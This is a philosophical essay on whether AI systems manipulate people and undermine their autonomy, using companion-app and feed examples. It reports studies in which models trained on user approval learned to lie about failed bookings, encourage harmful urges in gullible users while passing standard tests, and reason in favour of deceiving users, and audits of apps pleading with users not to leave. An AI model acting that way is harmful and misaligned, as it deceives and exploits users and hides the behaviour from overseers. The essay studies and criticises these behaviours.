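The advertiser is a harder case. A furniture shop tests fifty adverts and runs whichever sells the most sofas. The winner shows a man sitting alone on a broken sofa while his friends have a party elsewhere. Nobody at the shop meant any harm, but they never asked whether the advert would help people decide if they needed a sofa, so Klenk's account counts it as manipulation. That seems fair, but the account would also count a plain list of the sofa's measurements and price as manipulation if that had sold best, which is the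 same problem it had with the anti-smoking film.

Klenk anticipates the objection that a great deal of commerce will count as manipulation, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This is consistent, but if the price list and the plea are both manipulation, the word no longer identifies what Ana has to complain about. A better test is whether a tendency to bypass reason explains the advert. Under that test the price list isn't manipulation, because it sells sofas by informing people.

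A feed ranked by watch time shows the same difference. Klenk's own example is YouTube's "watch next" system, which selects videos for their effect on viewing, regardless of whether an extremist video gives the viewer any reason to watch. Tom's feed is therefore manipulative on Klenk's account, and probably on the other account too, if the angry posts are there because they hold his attention against his better judgment. But a feed of useful gardening tips ranked the same way would be manipulative only on Klenk's account. It is more plausible that the gardening feed is not manipulative, although "bypassing" is as vague here as in other definitions.

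In 2021 Klenk also doubted whether machines could aim to reveal reasons, because most of them could not represent causes. That doubt is weaker now, since a present-day chatbot can explain to Ana why she should go to bed. It is still uncertain whether its training favoured replies because they help people see such reasons.

### Manipulated without a manipulator

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk also approaches the problem from the side of the person influenced, defining manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains in the relevant way. Othello's jealousy would be no less manipulated if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. If a bad dream had given Othello the same false belief, his story would still be tragic, but he wouldn't have been a victim of manipulation.

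The phrase "in the relevant way" excludes some cases in which an injustice is only a distant cause. In an example Klenk takes from the philosopher David Enoch, kidnappers hold a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano, and she develops a passion for playing. The kidnapping led to her passion, but she could have developed it in similar circumstances without any injustice. An injustice also doesn't need a culprit. Before people had a term for sexual harassment, many women struggled to explain what had happened to them, and this was unjust even if no particular person had arranged it. Klenk concludes that technology without any intentions can contribute to an injustice and so leave people manipulated.

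The definition seems too broad. One of Klenk's examples is low underpasses that keep some citizens from reaching a public beach, and the chapter concludes that the city's architecture manipulates them. It would be more natural to say that the underpasses shut them out. The citizens know that they want to go to the beach, and nothing has influenced their judgment about it.

In Ana's case, applying the definition also requires saying which right the plea violates. If it is a right not to be manipulated, the definition is circular. It could instead be a right that companies not use her affection to undo her decisions, which would be worth defending whether or not anyone calls the violation manipulation. Klenk previously argued that machines are bound to be manipulative because they can't care about anyone's reasons. In a note to the chapter, Klenk is no longer sure, since this inability might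 instead mean that machines, like stones, are neither manipulative nor non-manipulative.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Engineers need criteria they can check. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four dimensions. One can try to attribute each dimension to a system without assuming that the system has a mind.

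A system has an **incentive** for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. Researchers can find incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions, through the things they affect, to the reward. If the arrows run from the reply to Ana's guilt, from her guilt to her next message, and from that message to the reward, training gives the system an incentive to make her feel guilty. If the only reward comes from an editor who checks grammar and never sees Ana's response, that path doesn't exist. An incentive may have no effect if the system never happens to try a plea. The period over which training adds up rewards also matters, because a long series of videos might make someone addicted even though no single video can.

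Carroll and colleagues say a system has **intent** if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's inner life. One test they describe is to change how the world responds to the system and see whether it adapts. If an app's pleas stopped working on users and it switched to flattery, which did work, that would suggest it had been pleading because of the effect. If it kept pleading, the plea would look more like a verbal habit. However, researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, and a modern language model's objectives are hard to determine from its internal workings.

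**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure by asking them, because the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows but doesn't agree is being coerced. The goodnight case is a counterexample, because Ana knows how the plea affects her and doesn't agree to it, yet nobody is coercing her.

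On one definition they discuss, an action **harms** someone if she would have been better off overall without it. To test this for Ana, a company could have the app just wish her a good night on randomly chosen evenings, and compare those with evenings when it makes the plea. It is harder to choose a comparison for Tom. Without this feed he might have had a chronological one, a competitor's or none at all, and his opinions might have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. Their answers would be close to a considered judgment, but a company that earns money from their time may not want to know them.

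### Where a plea can come from

The wording of a chatbot's plea for a user to stay doesn't reveal where the plea came from. A designer may have written it, or written an instruction telling the chatbot to discourage goodbyes. Training may have rewarded replies that kept users typing or won their approval. The model may also be imitating its training text, which includes novels, scripts and message boards where people beg each other not to hang up. It may continue a user's "goodnight" as if it were the start of such a scene. Carroll and colleagues note that developers would find it difficult to filter manipulation out of this text because manipulation can be subtle.

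A company can look for the source of a chatbot's pleas by reading its instructions and comparing its replies before and after reward training. If the model pleaded just as often before the training, imitation is the more likely source. The sources can also combine, as when imitation produces the first few pleas and reward training makes them common. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tests whether manipulative farewells keep people chatting after they meant to leave, but even a very effective farewell could come from instructions, imitation or reward training.

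Accounts that rely on function have trouble with pure imitation. If the model pleads only because people in its training text plead, the effect on Ana doesn't explain why the plea is there, at least not directly. In this respect the plea is more like the storm than the feed. The pleas acquire a function once the company notices that they bring in money and keeps them for that reason.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding engagement could favour chatbots' declarations of love and false claims to be sentient. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have both invited declarations of love and talked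 for longer. But training that simply favoured replies from long conversations would favour such declarations even if they did not lengthen conversations.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training rewards approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users it talked with and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the researchers repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

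| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie about the booking or steer users away from it |
| Advice on a risky act | A good experience after choosing the act | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

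Nobody instructed the model to do any of this, and at the start its behavior outside the advice setting was almost entirely good. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

In this first test, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. That is unrealistic for therapy talk, because many people would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement to relapse. So Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible, with background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and described the rest as independent. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others sensible advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

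So small a minority matters because a model can learn to treat it differently. Suppose that of 1,000 users, 20 approve only of encouragement and 980 only of good advice. A model that encourages everyone pleases 20 of them, and one that gives everyone good advice pleases 980. A model that can tell the groups apart pleases all 1,000, so training will push towards that as long as the conversations contain any usable clue. The behaviour is also easy to miss, since a tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it either, as the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

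The remedies disappointed the researchers. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful replies but improved the model's test scores, which could mislead a developer. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

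When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, the reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and it often endorsed manipulating or deceiving the user for the user's own benefit. This looks like intent in Carroll's sense. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the reply. The controlled comparison is stronger evidence of intent, because the same model gave different advice to users who differed only in how susceptible they seemed.

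The users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance what the susceptible ones would reward. The experiment therefore shows what training does if a few such people exist, as they surely do, but not how many there are. The training rewarded approval of replies in very short conversations, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot would learn to keep Ana up late. Attempts to train over as many as ten steps were too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

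*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) extends the finding from approval to competition. When models were trained to win sales, votes and social media audiences in simulations, better performance consistently went together with more harmful behaviour. Learning from the audience's written comments made models more competitive than the standard method of training on selected successful outputs, but on average the two methods had similar effects on harmful behaviour. The harm therefore doesn't seem specific to one training technique, though it varied between models and tasks.

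Training that is less obviously commercial may have a similar effect. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) argues that a chatbot trained on people's scores of its answers may learn to validate users' beliefs, because validation feels good to the scorers. This likely mechanism applies even to companies that never measure engagement. But Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid person who will rate it. It can therefore learn what pleases raters in general, but it can't single out the gullible ones.

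### Who is responsible

If a designer wrote the plea, the designer is responsible, along with whoever approved it. If training produced it, the engineers may honestly say they never wanted it. But the company decided what to reward and how much to test before release, and since the experiments with simulated users, it can hardly call the result unforeseeable. If the model picked up the plea from novels, responsibility is more divided. The developer chose the training text but can't foresee every product that others will build on the model. The business that runs the app may have no access to that text, but it turned the model into a companion and can read what the model writes when people say goodnight. Whatever the origin, a company that finds the pleas in its records and keeps them because revenue is up is responsible for them too.

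*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we can attribute intention to a system based on its designer's intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the foreseeable effects. It concedes that this becomes more complicated when a system acts independently of its designer. For moral blame, though, foreseeable effects are often enough. If someone falls into a hole that a builder left in the pavement overnight, people blame the builder even though he didn't intend the fall.

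The public often assumes that manipulation is intentional. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users thought OpenAI had deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable to keep them engaged and attract subscribers. Only about 0.05% of the discussion named training on human feedback as the main cause, and some users thought everyone who used the system had shaped it. These opinions aren't evidence of what happened inside the company. But if people expect manipulation to be deliberate, a company that can show it had no such plan may escape blame it deserves.

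Some people worry that calling the system itself manipulative lets its makers use "the algorithm did it" as an excuse. Klenk concedes that if people can be manipulated without a manipulator, there may be nobody to blame for some past cases, but adds that inventors and companies are still answerable for what they release and have a duty to prevent further harm. Carroll and colleagues also maintain that ascribing intent to a system doesn't absolve its designers. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* goes further and argues that identifying the algorithm as the manipulator makes responsibility clearer, because it shifts attention from what a particular engineer intended to the precautions the company should have taken.

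The case for calling a chatbot manipulative without proving intent is stronger than the case against it, provided that the word describes the chatbot in the way that "dangerous" describes a dog. Calling a dog dangerous doesn't excuse its owner, and it gives the owner a reason to muzzle it. If critics had to prove intent first, companies would be better off not checking whether their chatbots manipulate people. "The company released a manipulative chatbot" is still a better description than "the chatbot manipulated Ana", because it includes the company's role.

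## The argument that emotional manipulation takes away autonomy

Losing forty minutes of sleep is a small harm, but people who object to Ana's app usually think it did her a greater one by undermining her autonomy, meaning her capacity to examine her motives and act on those she accepts as her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which concerns whether people are able to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires, values and emotions that move them are independent and authentic. Ana was free to close the app, but critics object that the guilt and tenderness that kept her there were the company's doing rather than her own.

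Lydia Farina turns this complaint into an argument about AI systems that recognise people's emotions and predict the behaviour that follows. In slightly simpler wording, it goes:

1. Properly designed AI systems can manipulate people's emotions and behaviour, including by inducing or regulating emotion.
2. Emotion influences practical deliberation, meaning people's ability to evaluate themselves on reflection.
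3. So AI systems can restrict or interfere with people's practical deliberation.
4. Practical deliberation is what justifies calling someone an autonomous agent.
5. So AI systems can restrict autonomous agency, by reducing or removing people's capacity to justify what they do.

Farina supports the first premise with a hypothetical feed that, like Tom's, recommends articles similar to one that has made the user angry. The system could also use that anger to get the user to sign a petition or join a group. Farina mentions a real example too, the film *Before We Disappear*, whose software reads viewers' moods and chooses one of three endings. The film is evidence that a system can adapt to people's emotions, but not that it can steer them.

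Farina doesn't object to all influence. If you tell a friend that you'd like to run more but hate running alone, and she texts one morning to invite you on a run, she influences you without manipulating you, because you know why she invited you. In the feed case, the user doesn't know why the system recommends an article.

### Two views of what emotion does in deliberation

Farina offers two readings of the second premise. On the stronger one, which she takes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a moral judgment is a feeling, and people reason afterwards to justify it. Whoever controls the feeling therefore controls the judgment. If the plea makes Ana feel that leaving would be unkind, she has already judged that it would be, and any argument she gives for staying comes after that judgment.

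This reading would undermine the argument. If reasoning only justifies verdicts that people have already reached, then it wasn't guiding Ana before she installed the app, so the app can't take that guidance away. The fourth premise would also be in doubt, since deliberation of that kind hardly justifies calling anybody autonomous. Haidt's view is also about moral judgments, and Ana's judgment that she should get some sleep isn't obviously a moral one. Farina suggests that the point may extend to reasoning in general because emotions motivate people, but that needs more argument.

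The weaker reading comes from the philosopher Christine Tappolet, who holds that emotions are perceptions of value. They make what a person cares about stand out, as when Ana's dread of a tired morning reminds her that her work matters to her. On this view, a system that induces a misplaced emotion is like someone who tampers with a pilot's altimeter. The pilot can still reason, but from a false altitude. This makes the second premise plausible and leaves a role for deliberation. But people can correct for a misleading perception. A stick half under water still looks bent to people who know it's straight, and Ana may go on feeling guilty while knowing that she owes the app nothing.

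Ana's deliberation seems to have worked. She concluded that she should go to bed, and she still thought so while she typed. The plea stopped her from acting on that conclusion, but Farina's third step is about deliberation itself. The argument would fit better if the plea persuaded Ana for ten minutes that sleep hardly matters. To cover the original story, it would have to add that autonomous people act on their conclusions. That seems a fair addition, since few people would call someone autonomous who could reflect but never act on their conclusions.

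The fourth premise needs another repair because it is about what justifies calling someone autonomous, and a person can lose that justification without losing their autonomy. Farina also makes the stronger claim that interfering with the capacity for reflection directly restricts autonomy, and the argument works better with that claim as its fourth premise.

### Procedural independence

If reflection is part of autonomy, it matters what counts as interfering with it. In an influential account, *The Concept of Autonomy*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (1981) held that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and when the way they come to do so meets certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his wording of the second condition, that nothing may influence people in ways that make this process "in some way alien to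 the individual". Dworkin called this condition procedural independence, which Cowie explains as freedom from factors that compromise or subvert people's ability to reflect on themselves and decide rationally. Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, came to think that autonomy involves being able to ask whether they do.

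This approach is appealing partly because, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* notes, it allows people to hold any values they accept on their own. A critic of Ana's app therefore doesn't have to claim that sleep is better than conversation. Someone who decides after careful thought to spend every night talking to a chatbot could still be autonomous.

It is hard to say which factors subvert reflection. The Routledge entry lists psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning, and adds that the theory has to spell these out. Because the list includes manipulation, manipulation undermines autonomy by definition, which doesn't help anyone decide whether the plea undermined Ana's autonomy. To decide that, one has to look at how the plea affected her ability to reflect and make decisions.

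Cowie mentions that deception gives people a false impression of their options, so they can't choose rationally between them. Critics can check for deception without first settling what manipulation is. Cowie also reports an argument by Holger Baumann and Sabine Döring that when others learn about a person's emotional state, they can use this information to restrict that person's options in ways the person wouldn't choose. Baumann and Döring conclude that people who have such information must not use it to exploit someone's vulnerabilities.

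The timed plea, which the app saves for evenings when it predicts that Ana is lonely, clearly compromises her procedural independence. The open plea uses no such prediction, and Ana can think about it for as long as she likes. It could compromise her independence only by making reflection harder, for instance by asking whether she really has to go after she has decided to. That is a matter of degree, and ordinary appeals such as a baby's crying also make reflection harder.

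### Objections to Farina's argument

One objection is that a possible effect need not be common or large. Farina admits that some people will resist, and claims only that manipulation is "possible in some cases for some agents". That claim is hard to deny, because one effective post and one impressionable user would make it true, and it might be true of sad songs as well.

Farina's best reply is that a company can repeat a small effect on a huge scale, and may have a financial reason to. In the invented trial of three replies to "goodnight", the line about loneliness kept nine more users in every hundred typing than "Sleep well" did. If a million users all saw the line one night, it would keep an extra 90,000 of them talking. But some of the 90,000 would have changed their minds happily, and a slight push on each of the others isn't a great loss of autonomy for anybody. Farina's reply is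 a good reason to measure the effect, but we can't learn the size of the effect from the argument alone.

Another objection is that everyone's feelings depend on their surroundings. Weather, music and colleagues all affect how people feel and act, and nobody thinks that bad weather takes away their autonomy. Farina herself relies on the influence of surroundings when she answers the objection that a user whom nobody forces must keep some autonomy. She cites psychological experiments in which people's situations strongly affected their behaviour. Critics have since attacked some of these, notably the Stanford prison experiment. But even if they were all sound, they would make AI seem less special, because they produced their effects without it.

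The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar objection with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle Jones to shove a rival for a job out just before the door closes so that he misses his interview. Likewise, the fact that people can't avoid influencing each other doesn't excuse doing it deliberately. The shove is wrong, but the rival would also miss his interview if the crowd pushed him out by accident. Deliberate influence can therefore be more wrong than accidental influence without taking away more autonomy.

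Farina more usefully points out that people can gain some control over their emotions by controlling their surroundings. If she knows that someone's racist remarks will make her angry, she can avoid him. Ana can likewise avoid a café that makes her melancholy. But an app, unlike the café, can message her at eleven and change its content when the old content stops affecting her. Tom has even less control, because he can't tell which post will enrage him until he has read it. So affective AI may be special because it can adjust to people faster than they can adjust to it. A possessive partner can do this too, though, and Ana can still delete the app.

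A harder objection to answer is that Ana kept her autonomy and merely failed to use it. Autonomy is a capacity, and people don't lose a capacity every time they fail to exercise it. The philosopher Sarah Buss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, points out that manipulation leaves its targets able to choose and typically relies on their choosing. She also doubts that autonomous people would always refuse to let others manipulate them, since so much of courtship consists of manipulation.

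Those who think manipulation takes away autonomy can reply that pressure and false information make it harder for people to achieve their chosen aims, which is a loss of autonomy in one sense. Massimo Renzo's account suggests another reply. He agrees that manipulated people can still respond to reasons, but says that this capacity is "not extinguished, but exploited". Ana's company uses her readiness to respond when someone seems lonely, a trait she would probably be sorry to lose.

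Both replies are reasonable, but they support a weaker conclusion than Farina's. Someone who tickles a pianist during a concert spoils the performance but leaves her ability to play intact. Similarly, the plea may interfere with Ana's exercise of her autonomy on one evening. To reduce her capacity for autonomy, the app would probably have to influence her for months, until she no longer asked herself at eleven whether it was time to stop.

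### Huckleberry Finn

Everyone so far has assumed that Ana's judgment is wiser than her impulse. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, discusses a case from Mark Twain's novel in which the impulse is wiser. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He grew up among people who treat slaves as property, so he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never harmed him. He decides to turn Jim in, and at once feels "light as a feather". But as he paddles towards the shore, Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has now. Two men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on the raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth but can't, and says that the man is white. Afterwards he is ashamed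 of his weakness.

Bennett stresses that all the reasons Huck considers favor obeying his conscience. Huck's only motive for doing otherwise is sympathy, which Bennett regards as a feeling and not a judgment about what to do. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder use the term "inverse akrasia" for cases like this, in which people do the right thing by acting against their own judgment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a less dramatic example from Arpaly. Emily has always thought it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry. She grows restless and sad, discounts these feelings whenever she reconsiders, and finally quits on impulse. But she had good reason to feel this way, because her talents don't suit a career in chemistry. "An agent's best judgment is just another belief," Arpaly writes, and Emily's judgment conflicts with many of her other beliefs and desires. Traditionalists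 reply that someone who ignores her own conclusion is reasoning badly even if things turn out well. They may be right about her reasoning, but it doesn't follow that she should have stayed. In a passage quoted in the blog post *acting rationally* (2019), Arpaly expressly declines to advise people to act against their best judgments.

Huck's case is more disputed than Emily's. In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton argues that Huck has no settled judgment to act against. When Twain revised the episode for public readings, he had Huck add that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Holton concludes that Huck is torn between his conscience and a feeling that he already half recognises as moral. If so, the case isn't akrasia, but Huck's feeling still guides him better than the principles he was taught.

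Tappolet (2006), in *Autonomy and the Emotions*, uses Huck to argue against theories that identify people with their reason. These theories imply that Huck's true self wanted to turn Jim in, and that he deserves no credit for failing to. Tappolet instead identifies people with what they care about. To care about someone is to be disposed to feel joy when things go well for them, sadness when things go badly, and so on. An action is autonomous if it results from a person's most central care, provided that this care developed naturally. The most central care is the one with the most connections to the rest of what the person thinks, wants and feels. It need not be the strongest at the moment, so a craving can determine what an addict does today even if it has few of these connections.

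On this account, Huck is autonomous if his friendship with Jim is central to him. Ana probably isn't autonomous when she stays up with the app, if her work and health are connected with far more of her life than the app is. But a lonely man whose closest relationship is with his companion app would be autonomous when he stays up with it, unless he came to care about it in the wrong way.

Jim's words to Huck resemble the app's plea to Ana. In both cases, someone who is leaving hears how much another needs them and loses their resolve. Yet Jim more plausibly served Huck's autonomy than undermined it, which suggests that strengthening an impulse against a person's judgment doesn't always undermine autonomy. Tappolet points out that Huck judged hastily, and that if he had thought harder he would have considered other things, such as that Jim was his friend, trusted him and wanted to be free.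 Jim's words made Huck feel the force of those facts. Döring makes a related point in *Huckleberry Finn*, an article named after the novel, where she argues that Huck's sympathy is rational because it is appropriate to something in his actual situation. If the app isn't lonely, it is hard to say what its plea is appropriate to.

A system that strengthens a feeling can therefore help a person when the feeling responds to reasons that the person's judgment has missed. Suppose that Emily talks to a chatbot every evening, and it truthfully reminds her that she hasn't said anything cheerful about chemistry since March. This could make her sadder and more likely to quit, but it would give her something to weigh. If the chatbot instead made up remarks about her colleagues to make her feel stupid, she might quit in the same week and be just as well off, but she wouldn't understand her reasons any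 better.

This does not show that companies should strengthen whichever impulses seem wise to them. Bennett also describes a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor, and in that case her sympathy would be the wrong guide. Huck's guilt was also a feeling, and a system could have strengthened it as easily as his sympathy. He would then have turned Jim in with a clear conscience. That system would pass a test that rules out only influences opposed to a person's judgment.

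People sometimes manipulate others to help them stick to a sound judgment. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He seems to support her autonomy overall, yet it would have been better to help her without manipulating her. One explanation is that he briefly undermines her autonomy to protect it in the long run. Renzo thinks Irving still imposes an end on Tonya, even though that end is her own. This objection wouldn't apply to Priya's scolding app, since she asked for the scolding.

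### When a system changes what a person wants

Suppose that two years later Ana no longer sets herself a bedtime. She finds her friends slow and demanding compared with the app, and she has lost interest in her work. When her sister asks, she says she has never enjoyed her evenings more. The app doesn't need to plead with her. No impulse opposes her judgment, so she isn't weak-willed, and she accepts her motives when she reflects on them. If we judge only by her present state of mind, she is more autonomous than she was on the night she stayed up against her will.

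*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) calls this kind of change affective self-alienation, in which people's emotional responses gradually become estranged from their own evaluative history and come to reflect the system's shaping. The change affects what people notice as well as what they want, because emotions direct attention. If Ana no longer feels a pang when she misses a friend's birthday, she may stop noticing birthdays. She then can't easily tell that she has stopped caring, because the feelings that would have alerted her have changed.

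Ifländer and colleagues compare this with adaptive preferences, which are wants that people adjust to their circumstances. The standard example is the fable's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Like the fox, people with affective self-alienation come to endorse attitudes that outside conditions have shaped. Ifländer and colleagues see a difference in that affective self-alienation involves shaping feelings directly instead of through beliefs, options or social constraints. This difference may be smaller than it seems, since the fox presumably feels differently about grapes too. A clearer difference is that the fox could never reach the grapes, whereas Ana's friends were available the whole time.

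The paper makes a conceptual case and doesn't measure how often such changes occur. Measuring them would be difficult because, as the paper acknowledges, researchers can't rely only on what people say while the change is under way. This creates a risk that no evidence could ever count against the diagnosis. Ana saying she is unhappy could be taken as evidence that the app has harmed her, but so could her saying she is happy, on the grounds that the harm is too thorough for her to notice.

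A good marriage, a new country or a demanding teacher can also change someone's feelings over several years. Many people would have found their present tastes absurd at sixteen. A change from one's earlier values can't be enough for alienation, because then growing up would count as alienation too. Anyone who objects to Ana's new preferences has to explain what was wrong with the way she acquired them.

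### Theories that look at a desire's history

Several philosophers have tried to provide one. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts theories such as Harry Frankfurt's, which look at the structure of a person's desires, with procedural theories, among which it includes those of Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. Ana passes a purely structural test, because she now wants to have the desires she has. She could still fail a test that looks at how she came to have them.

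In his 1991 article *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman proposed that people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they attended to how it developed and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended to it. Their lack of resistance must also not result from anything that inhibits reflection, and their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns Beth, a philosophy professor who works less hard than her most productive colleague. Their dean hires brainwashers, who give Beth the colleague's values overnight without her knowledge. The next morning both professors love their work above everything and approve of themselves for it. Mele thinks that only the colleague is autonomous in this respect, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

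The example is a persuasive argument that history matters, but Ana's situation is much less clear than Beth's. Nobody changed Ana overnight, and on each of several hundred evenings she could have thought about what was happening. Tappolet's condition that cares must develop "naturally" has the same difficulty. She counts neurosurgery, hypnosis and brainwashing as plainly unnatural, but concedes that there may be no general way to separate manipulation from natural growth. She also points out that nobody chooses their first attachments, such as a fondness for the place where they grew up.

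Christman's test is more useful here, provided that it is applied at the right point in Ana's life. Ana might now approve of everything the company did, but the app has shaped the feelings she would judge it by. Two years ago, she might have objected, but she might also have objected to a wonderful job in another city. It seems fairest to ask what she would have thought along the way if she had known what the company was doing. Suppose she had learned in the third month that the app sounded a little hurt whenever she mentioned her friends, and that the company kept this behaviour because users who saw their friends less stayed longer. If she would have been angry, her later preference for the app isn't fully her own. She would have had little to resist if the app had simply been good company and her friends had been dull.

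We can't run that test in retrospect, but we can approximate it. Someone could show Ana the records of how the app responded when she tried to leave, and she could spend a month without the app. If she then wanted it back, we would have more reason to think the preference was her own. The evidence would be imperfect, because people also miss relationships that were bad for them.

### Is the person still responsible?

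Farina concludes that it is difficult to hold people responsible for what they do when an AI system manipulates them in this way. This hardly matters for Ana's lost sleep, because she harmed mainly herself. It matters more if Tom, enraged by a post that the ranking put in front of him, sends a stranger a vicious message.

Othello, one of Farina's own examples of manipulation, doesn't support her conclusion. Few readers think Iago's lies make Othello innocent of murdering his wife, though they blame Iago as well. Similarly, holding a platform responsible for provoking Tom doesn't make Tom's message any less his own, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided between them. The manipulation may mitigate his offence, as people often treat a crime of passion as less blameworthy than a cold-blooded one, but he is still responsible for it.

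Huck's case supports the same conclusion. If people were not responsible for acting on a strong feeling against their judgment, Huck would deserve no credit for protecting Jim. Most people do give him credit, so it is hard to argue that Tom deserves no blame merely because anger overcame his better judgment.

A person may have an excuse, however, if he couldn't have done otherwise. Tappolet mentions an agoraphobic who misses an appointment because fear makes it impossible for him to leave home, and it would be unfair to blame him. Tom would have a similar excuse if a product gave him an impulse he could not resist. He might also have an excuse if the system had deceived him about the facts, for instance with a convincing fake in which the stranger threatens his family.

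Philosophers of free will have mostly discussed a more extreme kind of manipulation, in which someone reprograms nearly all of a person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation and notes that people commonly think it deprives its victims of free will. It also reports that few philosophers have asked whether ordinary manipulation does the same to a lesser degree. Two years with a companion app would lie somewhere in between. If Ana now ignores her sister's calls because she no longer cares about them, then on a history-based theory she has a partial excuse, since the indifference isn't fully her own. Beth would have a very good excuse for anything her new values led her to do on the first morning. After ten years of living by those values, with plenty of chances to question them, she would have a much weaker one. Ana has had similar chances throughout,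 including each time her sister called.

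## What experiments and conversation records show

Ana's evening is an invented example. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on how often companion apps plead with people who say goodbye and how often the pleas work. The researchers audited six apps and then tested the apps' replies on volunteers.

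### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

An app can plead with users to stay only if they say they are leaving, and many presumably just close the window. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing app, and with an AI companion from an earlier study. The share rose with the length of the conversation and exceeded 50% in some of the longest. Longer conversations offer more chances of a match, but people who have talked for an hour may also feel they should say goodbye.

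In the audit, GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with an app. The researchers then sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times with each app. The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", but no real user wrote them.

By the researchers' criteria, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, the sixth app, never replied manipulatively, so an app can evidently let people leave. Including Flourish would lower the overall rate to 31%. In a test dialogue from *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety evaluation of AI companions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also lets a user leave without delay, though one dialogue is weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

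Two of the authors devised the categories and sorted the replies themselves. They agreed almost perfectly, so they applied the criteria consistently, but other people might not accept the criteria. The most common type of manipulative reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which hosts often say to guests. Without that category, about a quarter of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulative.

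The audit used new accounts or fresh conversations, so it can't show what an app says to someone who has used it for six months. It also can't show why the pleas occur. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, for example, so a plea may come from a user's script and not from the company.

### What the replies do to people

The abstract mentions four preregistered experiments, but the paper describes three. In the first, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie. A pop-up then prompted them to send one of three farewells. Jessie gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and people could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid them for the extra time but didn't tell them beforehand that they would.

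The table combines these results with those from the audit and a later experiment in which people rated how likely they would be to quit an app that replied this way. The audit percentages add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

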